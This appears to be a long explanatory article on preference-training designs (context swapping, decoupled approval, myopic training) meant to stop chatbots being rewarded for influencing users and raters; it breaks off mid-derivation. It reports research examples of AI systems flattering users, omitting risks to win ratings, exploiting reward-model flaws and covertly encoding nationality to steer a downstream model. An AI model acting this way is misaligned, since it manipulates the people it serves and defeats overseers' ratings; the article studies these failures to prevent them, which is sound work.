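# Training designs that cut the dependence of later contexts on earlier model outputs

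## How can a chatbot's earlier replies change the ratings of its later ones?

After a language model learns to predict text, developers use preference training to adjust it so that it gives replies people rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People usually rate one reply at a time, but a chatbot's earlier replies stay in the transcript, change what the user writes next, and sometimes change the person giving the ratings. Training can then reinforce a reply for its effect on someone, even if it answered the question poorly. Four training designs aim to prevent this, each by interrupting a different part of the process.

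### Contexts, replies and scores

The *context* is everything the model receives before it replies, mainly the conversation so far. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in each context. A *rater* scores the replies. The rater can be a person, but human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly gather a batch of them and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them and score replies in people's place.

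Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out the usual recipe. Each training item holds a context $x$, a reply $y^+$ that the human preferred and a reply $y^-$ that the human rejected. The reward model $r$ learns scores that make the human choices likely under the formula

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \text{ in } x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

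where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The policy then writes several replies to one context (16 in their experiments), the reward model scores each, and an update makes the above-average replies more probable and the rest less so. Both steps compare replies only within a single context. If something lifts every score in that context by the same amount, the comparison comes out as before.

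In a *contextual bandit*, a learner sees a context, picks an action, collects a reward and moves on to a new context that doesn't depend on the previous one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a version for language models in which the prompt is the context and the whole reply counts as one action. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states that this simplification is exact only if the chosen action has no effect on what comes next. That condition roughly holds for a translation service, since the next sentence a customer submits seldom depends on how the last one was translated.

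In a conversation, later contexts depend on the model's earlier replies. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe this process in *Regressing the Relative Future*. The user sends a message $x_1$, the model answers with $y_1$, and the user's next message $x_2$ comes from a distribution that depends on both $x_1$ and $y_1$. The context for the second reply is then $(x_1, y_1, x_2)$, which contains the first reply word for word and is also shaped by its effect on $x_2$.

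Most preference training ignores the effect of a chatbot's earlier replies on the ratings of its later ones. Gao and colleagues describe a standard shortcut in which developers treat all the earlier turns as one long context and optimise only the last reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta did this for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using stored, partial conversations from traffic and training the model on the final reply alone. The bandit assumption, that a reply does not affect later contexts, therefore holds in many training runs even though it is false of conversations. Whether a chatbot gains from influencing people depends on details of the training set-up that seem minor at first.

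### Three links from one reply to another's rating

According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a system has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. In a causal diagram, this incentive requires a path from the system's action through the event to the reward. A path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because the influence along it may be zero or negative. In a conversation, such paths depend on three links.

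The credit link runs from later ratings back to earlier replies. It exists when training adds up rewards over an *episode*, a stretch of interaction, and credits the total to every output in it. Baldo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in which a model counselled a simulated patient for up to four replies. They averaged the replies' scores and used the average to reinforce or discourage all of the replies. Under this rule, an opening reply that raises the fourth score becomes more probable, whatever its own score.

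A chatbot's earlier replies change the context for its later ones, including what the user believes or wants. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a learner's effect on its own inputs. Its main example is a news recommender whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve on this measure by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

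A chatbot's reply can change how a person rates later replies before any rating is recorded. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a human rater as having a "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. A rater may score the same reply in the same conversation differently depending on this state, and the system's own actions can change it.

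Each of the four designs goes for one of these links:

- Context swapping rotates several learners (a learner is one set of model weights under training) through several conversations, and so aims to cut the context link between a learner and its own earlier replies.
- Decoupled approval trains on the rating of a reply sampled separately from the one the user received, which aims at the rating link.
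- Training on fixed human-written conversations cuts the context link at its source, because the model only ever continues openings that people wrote before training began.
- Treating every turn as its own episode cuts the credit link, because no later rating counts towards an earlier reply.

### Where a person can be influenced at all

The clearest case is training on live ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users, who were played by language models. In one environment, a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks for advice. A user who goes ahead has a good experience, at least in the short run, and rates the rest of the conversation more generously. The chatbot learned to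 leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. The researchers call this environment unrealistic. The result is good evidence that ordinary training produces this kind of influence when it raises later ratings, but weak evidence about how often it would raise them with real people.

When a frozen reward model does the scoring, earlier replies can't change how later ones are scored, because the model's weights stay fixed while the policy trains and no person needs to read the replies. The policy can still exploit errors the reward model already has. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on reward-model scores alone, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The scores kept rising while the result on an outside counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The reward model did not change during this training, so the failure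 came from flaws it had at the start.

Freezing the reward model does not stop earlier replies from affecting later scores, because the model reads the conversation so far along with each new reply. Nie and colleagues found that raw scores often varied with features such as length and the number of turns. If training also credits later scores to an early reply, the policy can learn to write early replies that influence a simulated user and a fixed reward model in ways that raise later scores, even with no humans involved.

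After each new version of its chatbot, the Meta team collected new judgements from people and trained new reward models, through 15 versions in all. Some annotators read a stored conversation and judged the last reply. Others chatted with the character live and rated it after every turn, so by the fifth rating they had seen four earlier replies that may have influenced them. The team also trained models on real users' behaviour, for instance to predict whether someone would send another message within ten minutes. A frozen reward model therefore reflects any influence the previous chatbot had on the people who supplied its data, and repeated data collection can pass that influence from round to round.

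### Honesty, flattery and 0.3

An example with invented numbers can separate the kinds of influence. A user shows a chatbot a business plan and then asks a follow-up question, which gives two replies to rate. Each reply can be honest or flattering. A reply's merit is the rating it would get from a rater under no influence, here 0.6 for an honest reply and 0.5 for a flattering one.

In *delayed influence*, an output raises the ratings of later outputs. Suppose flattery puts the user in a good mood, which adds 0.3 to the next rating. The four possible conversations then score as follows.

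| First reply | Second reply | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 0.6 + 0.6 | 1.2 |
| honest | flattering | 0.6 + 0.5 | 1.1 |
| flattering | honest | 0.5 + 0.9 | 1.4 |
| flattering | flattering | 0.5 + 0.8 | 1.3 |

Training that adds up the two ratings will settle on flattery followed by honesty, because the flattery lowers the first rating by 0.1 but raises the second by 0.3. In the averaging scheme that Baldo and colleagues used, such a conversation would average 0.7, and one that was honest throughout would average 0.6. In a group of these two, the first would beat the group mean by 0.05, and every reply in it would get credit for that lead, including the flattering first one.

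*Myopic training* credits an output only with its own immediate reward. In reinforcement learning a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts, and myopic training sets $\gamma = 0$. Flattery in the first turn pays when $0.5 + 0.9\gamma$ exceeds $0.6 + 0.6\gamma$, that is, when $\gamma$ is above one third. At zero the comparison is 0.5 against 0.6 and honesty wins. It wins in the second turn as well, by 0.6 to 0.5 or by 0.9 to 0.8, since the good mood lifts both possible replies equally and drops out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove the general version for their own myopic method: at each step the system has an incentive to control the current reward and none to control later states or rewards. (The result concerns ordinary training only. An outer loop, such as a procedure that keeps the best-scoring of several learners,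 can bring the incentive back.)

Under *immediate influence*, sending an output raises whatever rating the rater gives just afterwards. Now flattery adds 0.3 to the current rating, so it scores 0.8 against 0.6 for honesty, and myopic training picks flattery. Shortening the horizon is no help because there is no horizon left to shorten. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, put this in a formula. Write $\delta(s,a)$ for the *approval* of action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the rater's judgement of how good the action is, expected consequences included but not observed. Write $c$ for the corruption that the action's aftermath adds to the recorded score. Myopic training then finds the action that maximises

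$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c \mid s,a],$$

when the developers wanted the one that maximises $\delta(s,a)$ alone. With the numbers above, any boost larger than 0.1 is enough to tip the choice.

Myopia can even make matters worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but later reduces the user's trust. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step always serves clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon would stop because its objective includes the later loss.

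The last kind, *self-favouring influence*, raises the ratings only of outputs like the one that caused it. For example, the flattery might persuade the user that a good adviser is a warm one. Once sent, it adds 0.3 to the rating of a flattering reply and nothing to that of an honest one. If the rater scores the reply that the user received, the ratings are the same as under immediate influence, with 0.8 for flattery and 0.6 for honesty. The two kinds of influence give different ratings when the rater scores, just after the flattery is sent, another reply that the model might have sent instead.

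| Rating given just after flattery went out | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Immediate influence | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Self-favouring influence | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The honest reply still rates higher when the influence is immediate, but it rates lower when a reply influences ratings in its own favour. Uesato and colleagues call actions that favour themselves in this way "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover them.

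### Removing an incentive is not forbidding a behaviour

Myopic training favours honesty in the delayed case only because it stops rewarding a reply for its effect on the next rating. It doesn't teach the policy that flattery is wrong. Suppose that in another context, such as a conversation with a grieving user, the kinder but less accurate reply merits 0.65 and the honest one still merits 0.6. The policy will send the kinder reply, and the next rating will still rise by 0.3. Krueger and colleagues explicitly distinguish between removing the incentive for a behaviour and preventing the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model may have picked up a "character" elsewhere in its training that pursues such strategies even when the reward doesn't encourage them.

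Krueger and colleagues think it is often worse to penalise every change in the user, because that rewards the system for keeping people as they are, and people should change their minds when they meet a good argument. A chatbot that explains a flaw in the business plan will also change how the user rates the next reply.

None of the four designs helps when raters simply like flattery. The example assumed that an uninfluenced rater gives flattery 0.5, but some would give it 0.7 even in a reply addressed to somebody else. Their judgement was off before the chatbot sent anything, so there is no link to cut. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly list sycophancy within a single reply among the problems their method cannot fix.

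## What does swapping learners between conversations remove, and where does it fail?

Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that myopic training doesn't always stop a learner from accepting a lower rating now in exchange for a higher one later. When they added a widely used procedure for tuning learning rates to myopic learners, without changing the reward, many of the learners learned to give up immediate reward in ways that improved their own future inputs.

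Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, their earlier workshop paper, reports success with a mitigation in a simple environment. The full paper tried swapping in three environments, and it failed in the most realistic one, a simulated news service.

### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish four things that people tend to conflate when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. A training method *reveals* the incentive to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and *hides* it otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it does behave that way.

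A news recommender has an incentive to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, because losing them would raise its accuracy. A myopic algorithm hides this incentive, but a procedure that compares several recommenders after a week may reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not act on it, since learning which articles repel which readers could be too hard, or changing readers' interests could raise accuracy more.

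A learner's good behavior is weak evidence that the training method hides the incentive, because the learner may not yet have learned to exploit it. The researchers therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They call these "unit tests", after the small checks programmers run on pieces of software.

### Selection on top of training

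The tuning procedure was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. It trains several learners side by side with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In the version used for the unit tests, it repeats four steps:

1. Each learner trains separately for an interval of $T$ steps.
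2. The procedure scores every learner.
3. It overwrites the weights and settings of the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth.
4. It changes the settings slightly at random, and training resumes.

The score in the second step can differ from the quantity the learners train on, which Jaderberg and colleagues present as an advantage. They trained 32 translation models by gradient descent and selected among them on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly. They also observed that copying quickly spreads the weights of agents that got lucky while exploring.

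An outer loop that copies the weights of high-scoring learners can undermine myopic training. The inner training does not optimise for future results, but a learner can score well because its past outputs left it with easier inputs, and the outer loop then copies its weights. This happens many times in a run, so it can spread a behaviour that the inner training would never have reinforced.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

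In the main unit test, a learner chooses at each step to cooperate or defect, and its own previous choice counts as the opponent's move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the previous choice, defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating yields more total discounted reward if the discount factor is above one half, but a properly myopic learner should defect. Cooperation is the failure here, contrary to the usual reading of the game, because it corresponds to flattering a user now for the sake of the next rating.

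The learner receives no observation, so it can't tell what it did last time. Its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it on only the immediate reward, using REINFORCE, a basic method that makes a choice more probable when reward follows it. The learners almost always learned to defect without an outer loop, but many learned to cooperate when population-based training was added as one, even though selection used only the reward from the last step of each interval. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Larger populations were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals gave selection more chances to copy it.

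The other unit test is about prediction. At each step a model guesses two random numbers with no information about them. Both average zero, so guessing zero twice gives the smallest expected squared error at that step. But if one particular guess exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step instead of spread out around zero. A model that always makes that guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its squared error but removes the error from the other number's variance, so the habit lowers total error whenever that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient training passed this test too, but large populations under population-based training often failed it.

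### How a single reward can favour the long view

Totalling rewards over a longer period can alone make selection favour cooperation. Over ten steps, a learner that always cooperates gets a total reward of 0, while one that always defects gets about −5. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward of the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1.

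Population-based training, though, produced cooperation even at $T = 1$, where it compares learners on one reward each. The proposed explanation is that a learner's current policy correlates with the state it can't observe. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the table.

The reward table is enough to work out how strong the correlation must be. Write $P(C \mid C)$ for the share of cooperative choices that come right after cooperation, and $P(C \mid D)$ for the share of defections that do. The average rewards are then

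$$\text{cooperate: } P(C \mid C) - 1, \qquad \text{defect: } P(C \mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and cooperation looks better whenever $P(C \mid C) - P(C \mid D) > \tfrac{1}{2}$. For a single REINFORCE learner with a fixed probability of defecting, successive choices are independent draws and the gap is zero. Across a population it can be close to 1, because habitual cooperators follow their own cooperation and habitual defectors follow their own defection. Selection compares across the population, so it rewards the cooperators for a state that their latest choice did nothing to bring about.

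A single learner can fall into the same error without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates how much each action earns and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In this test the estimates were plain averages of immediate reward, and the learner explored at random with probability 0.1. In 10 of 30 runs the learner ended up cooperating most of the time, and some learners were still doing so in longer runs of 50,000 steps. When the learner mostly cooperated, both averages hovered around −0.07. By the formulas above, about 93% of cooperative choices and 43% of defections had followed cooperation, and the two actions look equally good at this gap of one half. The balance sustains itself because a stray defection after a run of cooperation earns 1/2 and makes defecting look better, so the learner switches to it. The next defections earn −1/2 each and make defecting look worse again.

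The ten failures depended on how the learners were initialized. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without a start of that kind, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the correlation can mislead a myopic learner, but it provides little evidence about how often that would happen.

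More recent work suggests that the weakness also occurs outside this game. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) describes an environment that looks trivial but where Q-learning fails because the learner can't distinguish some of the underlying states. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that learners of this type may miss the best policy when rewards depend on the policy itself.

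Preference training for chatbots is partly protected from the correlation because the usual update compares several replies to the same context, so they all share the same history. Comparisons between whole chatbots lack this protection, so if a company compares two chatbots on one day's average rating, each score also depends on the users that chatbot has already influenced.

### Rotating the learners

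Context swapping breaks the connection between a learner and the state it left behind. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, it works like this:

1. At step $t$, learner $i$ enters environment $(i + t) \bmod N$.
2. It acts once and collects the reward.
3. It moves to the next environment. The one it leaves keeps whatever changes it made, and another learner arrives there.
4. After $T$ steps the outer loop scores each learner on the rewards it collected along its own path.

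In a chatbot version, each learner would write one reply in a conversation, receive the rating and move on, while the user continued with a different learner. In the business-plan example, an honest reply is rated 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, but flattery adds 0.3 to the next rating. Suppose learner A flatters first and is honest afterwards, while learner B is honest throughout. If each keeps its own user, A totals 1.4 and B 1.2. If they trade users after the first reply, A gets 0.5 and then 0.6, for a total of 1.1, while B gets 0.6 and then 0.9, for a total of 1.5, because the 0.3 from A's flattery now goes to B.

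The number of learners, $N$, has to exceed the selection interval, $T$. A learner returns to the same environment after $N$ steps, so if $N$ is larger than $T$, it visits each environment at most once before the next selection. With five learners and an interval of ten, each learner would visit every environment twice, and on the second visit it could benefit from any lasting change it had made on the first.

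Passing the benefit to another learner matters because population-based training ranks learners against each other. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner that cooperates raises the score of the next learner to arrive, which lowers its own relative standing. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0, with selection after every step and no other training. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2, and selection copies it over a second learner. They follow the example without rotation for one more round and describe a repeating cycle. Continuing the example by hand under the same rule gives a more definite ending, and the version with rotation has the opposite outcome.

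| Round | Defectors after copying, no rotation | Defectors after copying, with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 |

Without rotation, the defectors soon face their own defections, earn −1/2, and are replaced by cooperators. With rotation, the first defector moves to an environment where the last choice was cooperation and earns 1/2 again. A cooperator then enters the environment the defector left and earns −1, so selection overwrites it. Breaking ties differently changes the pace but not the outcome. The developer wanted myopic behaviour, which here means defecting, so rotation has the intended effect.

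### Results in the small tests

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. It was also effective when the outer loop added up rewards over several steps. No Q-learning run with swapping came to cooperate most of the time, whereas 10 of 30 did without it.

The exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this result. One possible cause is the rotation rule, under which learner $i$ always arrives where learner $i + 1$ has just been. If selection has replaced one of these two learners with a copy of the other, they have the same weights, so a policy that cooperates benefits its own copy. This seems more likely in a population of 10 than in one of 1,000. If this is the cause, shuffling the order at random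 should reduce cooperation somewhat, though nobody appears to have tried it.

The method also assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence one another. Separate games meet this assumption, but conversations may not. If one person rates replies in several conversations, flattery in the first can put that person in a good mood for the second. If the learner that flattered them is then moved to the second conversation, its earlier flattery may still affect the ratings it receives. A chatbot version would need separate raters, as well as separate users, for each conversation.

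### Why it failed on simulated news readers

The news simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step it draws a reader, choosing more loyal types more often. The recommender, a small neural network, receives the reader's type and puts one type of article at the top. The reader then clicks on something according to their interests. The reader's interest in the top article's topic grows, whatever the topic, and the loyalty of that type of reader changes depending on how much the top article interested them.

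Krueger and colleagues used population-based training on 20 recommenders, copying the most accurate at an interval of 10. This raised accuracy sooner than training them separately, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up the whole audience. More accurate recommenders might change their readers more under either method, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change above about 60% accuracy and less change below that. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit readers in this way.

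Swapping learners between conversations made no significant difference to how fast or how far the readers changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, swapping mainly hampered learning. The number of learners was twice the interval, so these results can't be due to violating the condition that relates the two.

The researchers attribute this to the environments diverging. All 20 copies of the environment started with the same readers, but each copy's readers then changed in response to what they saw, until the best recommendation in one copy could be wrong in another. The recommender receives the reader's type but nothing that identifies the copy, so the same input comes to require different predictions in different copies.

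This explains the poor learning better than it explains why swapping didn't reduce the change in the readers. Two other features of the simulation may have contributed. First, readers grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them, so some of the change happens even without an incentive to cause it. Second, changes in readers' tastes last, while a choice in the prisoner's dilemma affects only the next step, so part of a recommender's earlier effect can remain when it returns after 20 steps. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it is better evidence that swapping fails to protect users in such a setting than of why it fails.

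### What this means for personalised assistants

With personalised assistants, the environments diverge by design. After some months of use, one person's assistant should have learned that she wants short answers and dislikes being reassured, and another person's should have learned the opposite. How poorly swapping would suit this case depends on where the assistant stores those preferences.

If a developer adjusts a separate set of weights for each user, rotation undoes the personalisation. At every turn, each user would get an assistant adjusted for someone else, and each set of weights would train on other users. The same problem arises in the news simulation, and each user here corresponds to one of its copies.

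Swapping learners is more promising when the knowledge is in the context, as a transcript or a page of notes, because an arriving learner can read it and adapt. The news recommender couldn't do this. The notes can carry one learner's influence forward, but the resulting ratings go to other learners, so the first learner still gets no reward for that influence. However, any notes will leave out some things that affect the ratings, such as how much the user has come to trust the assistant or how far their opinions have moved. Learners would see these differences as unexplained variation in the ratings.

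Rotation works best when conversations are short and interchangeable, like a series of unrelated questions to a help desk. It works less well over long relationships, where an assistant has the most room to influence someone, because the copies differ most there.

### When every copy has the same weights

Chatbot training commonly updates one set of weights from many conversations at once. Krueger and colleagues tested populations of separate learners, so what follows is an inference from their procedure, not a finding. Whether swapping would help in chatbot training depends on whether the concern is the credit training gives to a reply or the selection between sets of weights.

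If all the learners have identical weights, rotating them doesn't change the conversations, because the same policy writes the next reply either way. Rotation can only change which ratings each reply gets credit for. If training adds up the ratings within each conversation, rotation has no effect, because the flattering first reply still gets credit for the 0.9 rating that follows it.

Suppose instead that training adds up the ratings along each copy's path. After flattering one user, a copy moves to another user whom the flattery never reached. Its next rating, $R'$, doesn't depend on the earlier reply $y$. In a policy gradient update (the family of methods that includes REINFORCE), that rating contributes

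$$\mathbb{E}\big[R' \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives reply $y$ in context $x$. The later ratings push the flattering reply up as much as down, so on average they only add noise. A developer could get the same incentive more cheaply by setting the discount factor to zero and not rotating anything.

Using a different model for the later steps doesn't help either if the earlier model is still rewarded for their results. In a test by Farquhar and colleagues, one model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a separate, frozen model decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer, and they rewarded the rewriting model based on the decision. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen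 model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

Rotating learners may not help when selection is between sets of weights. Suppose a company trains several candidate chatbots and keeps the one with the best average rating. If each candidate has its own users, rotating copies of that candidate among them still gives it all the benefit of its influence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a candidate that always cooperates would average 0 and one that always defects would average −1/2, with or without rotation, so the company would keep the cooperator. Rotation helps only if different candidates take turns with the same user, so that one candidate's flattery raises a competitor's score. Product tests commonly keep each user on one version throughout, which gives people a consistent experience but also gives each version the full benefit of its influence.

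### Language models since 2020

No published trial appears to have tested context swapping on a language model, and the evidence for it is still the toy experiments from 2020. Population-based training, which is usually paired with it, has since been tried on language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (November 2026), Xu, Petrenko and colleagues applied it to populations of eight models, noting that it had seen little use at this stage of training. The populations did better than eight independent runs with the same computing budget on puzzles, reasoning problems and software tool use. The gain was largest when the initial settings were poor, in which case the population averaged 76.4% on the puzzles, compared with 40.9% for the independent runs.

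Xu and colleagues don't rotate their models and have little reason to, because they select on a fixed set of held-out tasks, which a model's earlier behavior can't make easier. Applying the same selection to ratings from returning users would create the incentive that swapping is meant to remove. Results like these make that use of selection more tempting. Eight learners would be enough for a rotation only if selection happened at least once every seven replies.

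### Influence that rotation leaves in place

Swapping does nothing about immediate influence, because the flattering learner collects the raised rating before it moves on.

Self-favouring influence can also survive rotation if it raises the ratings of other learners that behave the same way. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that flattery adds 0.3 to the next rating only if the next reply also flatters. If a share $p$ of the learners flatter and learners follow one another at random, a flattering learner averages $0.5 + 0.3p$ and an honest one averages 0.6. Honest learners score higher until $p$ passes one third. Beyond that, selection spreads flattery, even though no learner ever returns to a user it has flattered. Developers usually start every learner from the same pretrained model, so if that model already flatters often, the population could start above one third.

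## Why does rating a reply that was not sent protect the rating?

Decoupled approval is meant for immediate influence, where sending a reply raises the next rating. The model independently samples two replies to the same context. The user receives the first, the rater scores the second, and training updates the policy using only the second. Flattery in the first reply may still make the rater more generous, but the extra points go to the second reply, which is no more likely to be flattering because the first one was.

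Uesato and colleagues published the method in 2020. It has three main forerunners, none of them about chatbots.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes a machine, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh's rating already allows for the consequences he expects, so Arthur doesn't have to pursue them. But Hugh's judgement limits Arthur's choices. At chess, for example, Arthur plays moves that look good to Hugh, which may not be the best ones. In one version, Arthur learns from examples, and Hugh may rate any action, including one that Arthur never took. Christiano expected this version of Arthur to make no effort to manipulate the ratings, but he offered no proof and wouldn't have used it where the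 stakes were high.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what a learner can do when its reward signal is sometimes wrong. Its example is a house robot whose sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower, giving it the maximum reward. If any pattern of error is possible, the robot can't work out that the shower is the problem, since the reward for baking cakes might be the false one. For every world there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ but the errors make the observed signal the same. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about the errors.

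They also noticed that an ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the observed reward is too high, the learner has no other observation to check it against. They proposed *decoupled* feedback, which lets the learner observe one state's reward while it is in another. If at most $q$ states produce false observations, and each state's reward is observed from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote always gives the true reward.

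The third forerunner is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to reward an oracle for accurate forecasts but not for influencing its readers. The oracle can earn a reward only in rare, randomly chosen "erasure" events, when nobody reads the answer and an automatic system later checks it against what happened. If people read the answer, the reward is zero.

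One experiment tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the result. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 70% of that plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but stayed above zero on read ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Under the same formula, a network trained on read forecasts would settle on 10.5 for this company, since publishing that forecast would lead to a profit of 10.5.

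*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that an erasure just means the episode was randomly selected for training. The oracle learns nothing from the other episodes. Decoupled approval separates the reply that is sent from the reply that is rated within a single turn, so every turn can supply both a reply for the user and a rating for training.

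### True approval, corruption and observed approval

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, set out the formal model behind the method. Write $s$ for the current state, which for a chatbot means the context together with the rater's frame of mind. The model sends a reply $a$ and submits a *query* $k$, the reply it wants rated. Sending $a$ moves the world to a new state $s'$. Three quantities then matter:

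- The *true approval* $\delta(s,k)$ is what the rater would say about $k$ under no influence.
- The *corruption function* $c$ describes how the new state distorts that judgement.
- The *observed approval* $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$ is the number that reaches the training algorithm.

In an example about a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define the corruption as the difference between the preferences a user reports and the idealised preferences the user had before any manipulation.

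Uesato and colleagues assume that the corruption adds the same amount to every possible query in a given state:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

They call this *additive, query-independent* corruption. Their example is a button that adds points to the agent's score when pressed. The offset $c_{s'}$ can be any size and can depend on the sent reply, through the state that reply leads to, but not on the query. Immediate influence fits this description, but self-favouring influence doesn't.

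The researchers think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It seems especially doubtful for chatbots, because a robot can describe an action to a rater without performing it, but a rater has to read a chatbot's reply to rate it. A rater who reads a flattering reply about their own business plan may be flattered by it, even if the chatbot sent a different one.

### The algorithm

The policy-gradient version, DA-PG, has parameters $\theta$, which for a language model are its weights, and a step size $\alpha$. It works as follows:

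1. Start with some initial parameters.
2. Observe the current state $s$.
3. Draw a reply $a$ from the policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$. Draw a query $k$ from the same policy, independently.
4. Send $a$, which leads to the next state $s'$. Collect the observed approval $\tilde d$ of $k$.
5. Update the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.
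6. Continue from $s'$.

The gradient in step 5, known as the *score function*, is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $k$ more probable. A high rating moves them further in that direction than a low one. If the learner used one draw for both purposes, so that $k = a$, this would be ordinary myopic training on approval.

Much of the appeal of decoupling is that the chatbot can answer at once and the rating can come later. Uesato and colleagues compare it with a safer but impractical method, in which a person rates each proposed action before the system carries it out. An action can't corrupt a rating that already exists, but the system has to wait for a person at every step.

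The rater has to judge a reply without seeing what it would have led to, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a safety benefit. They rank ways of producing approval by how much the approval depends on the outcome, and place predictions made without watching the system's next actions among the safer ones. An overseer who scores the outcome may reward a trick without realising it.

### Why the corruption cancels

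Under the assumption, the observed approval is $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, so the average update in state $s$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The first part is the update that uncorrupted ratings would give. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on the sent reply $a$ and on chance events in the world, while the score function depends only on $k$. The learner drew $a$ and $k$ independently, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

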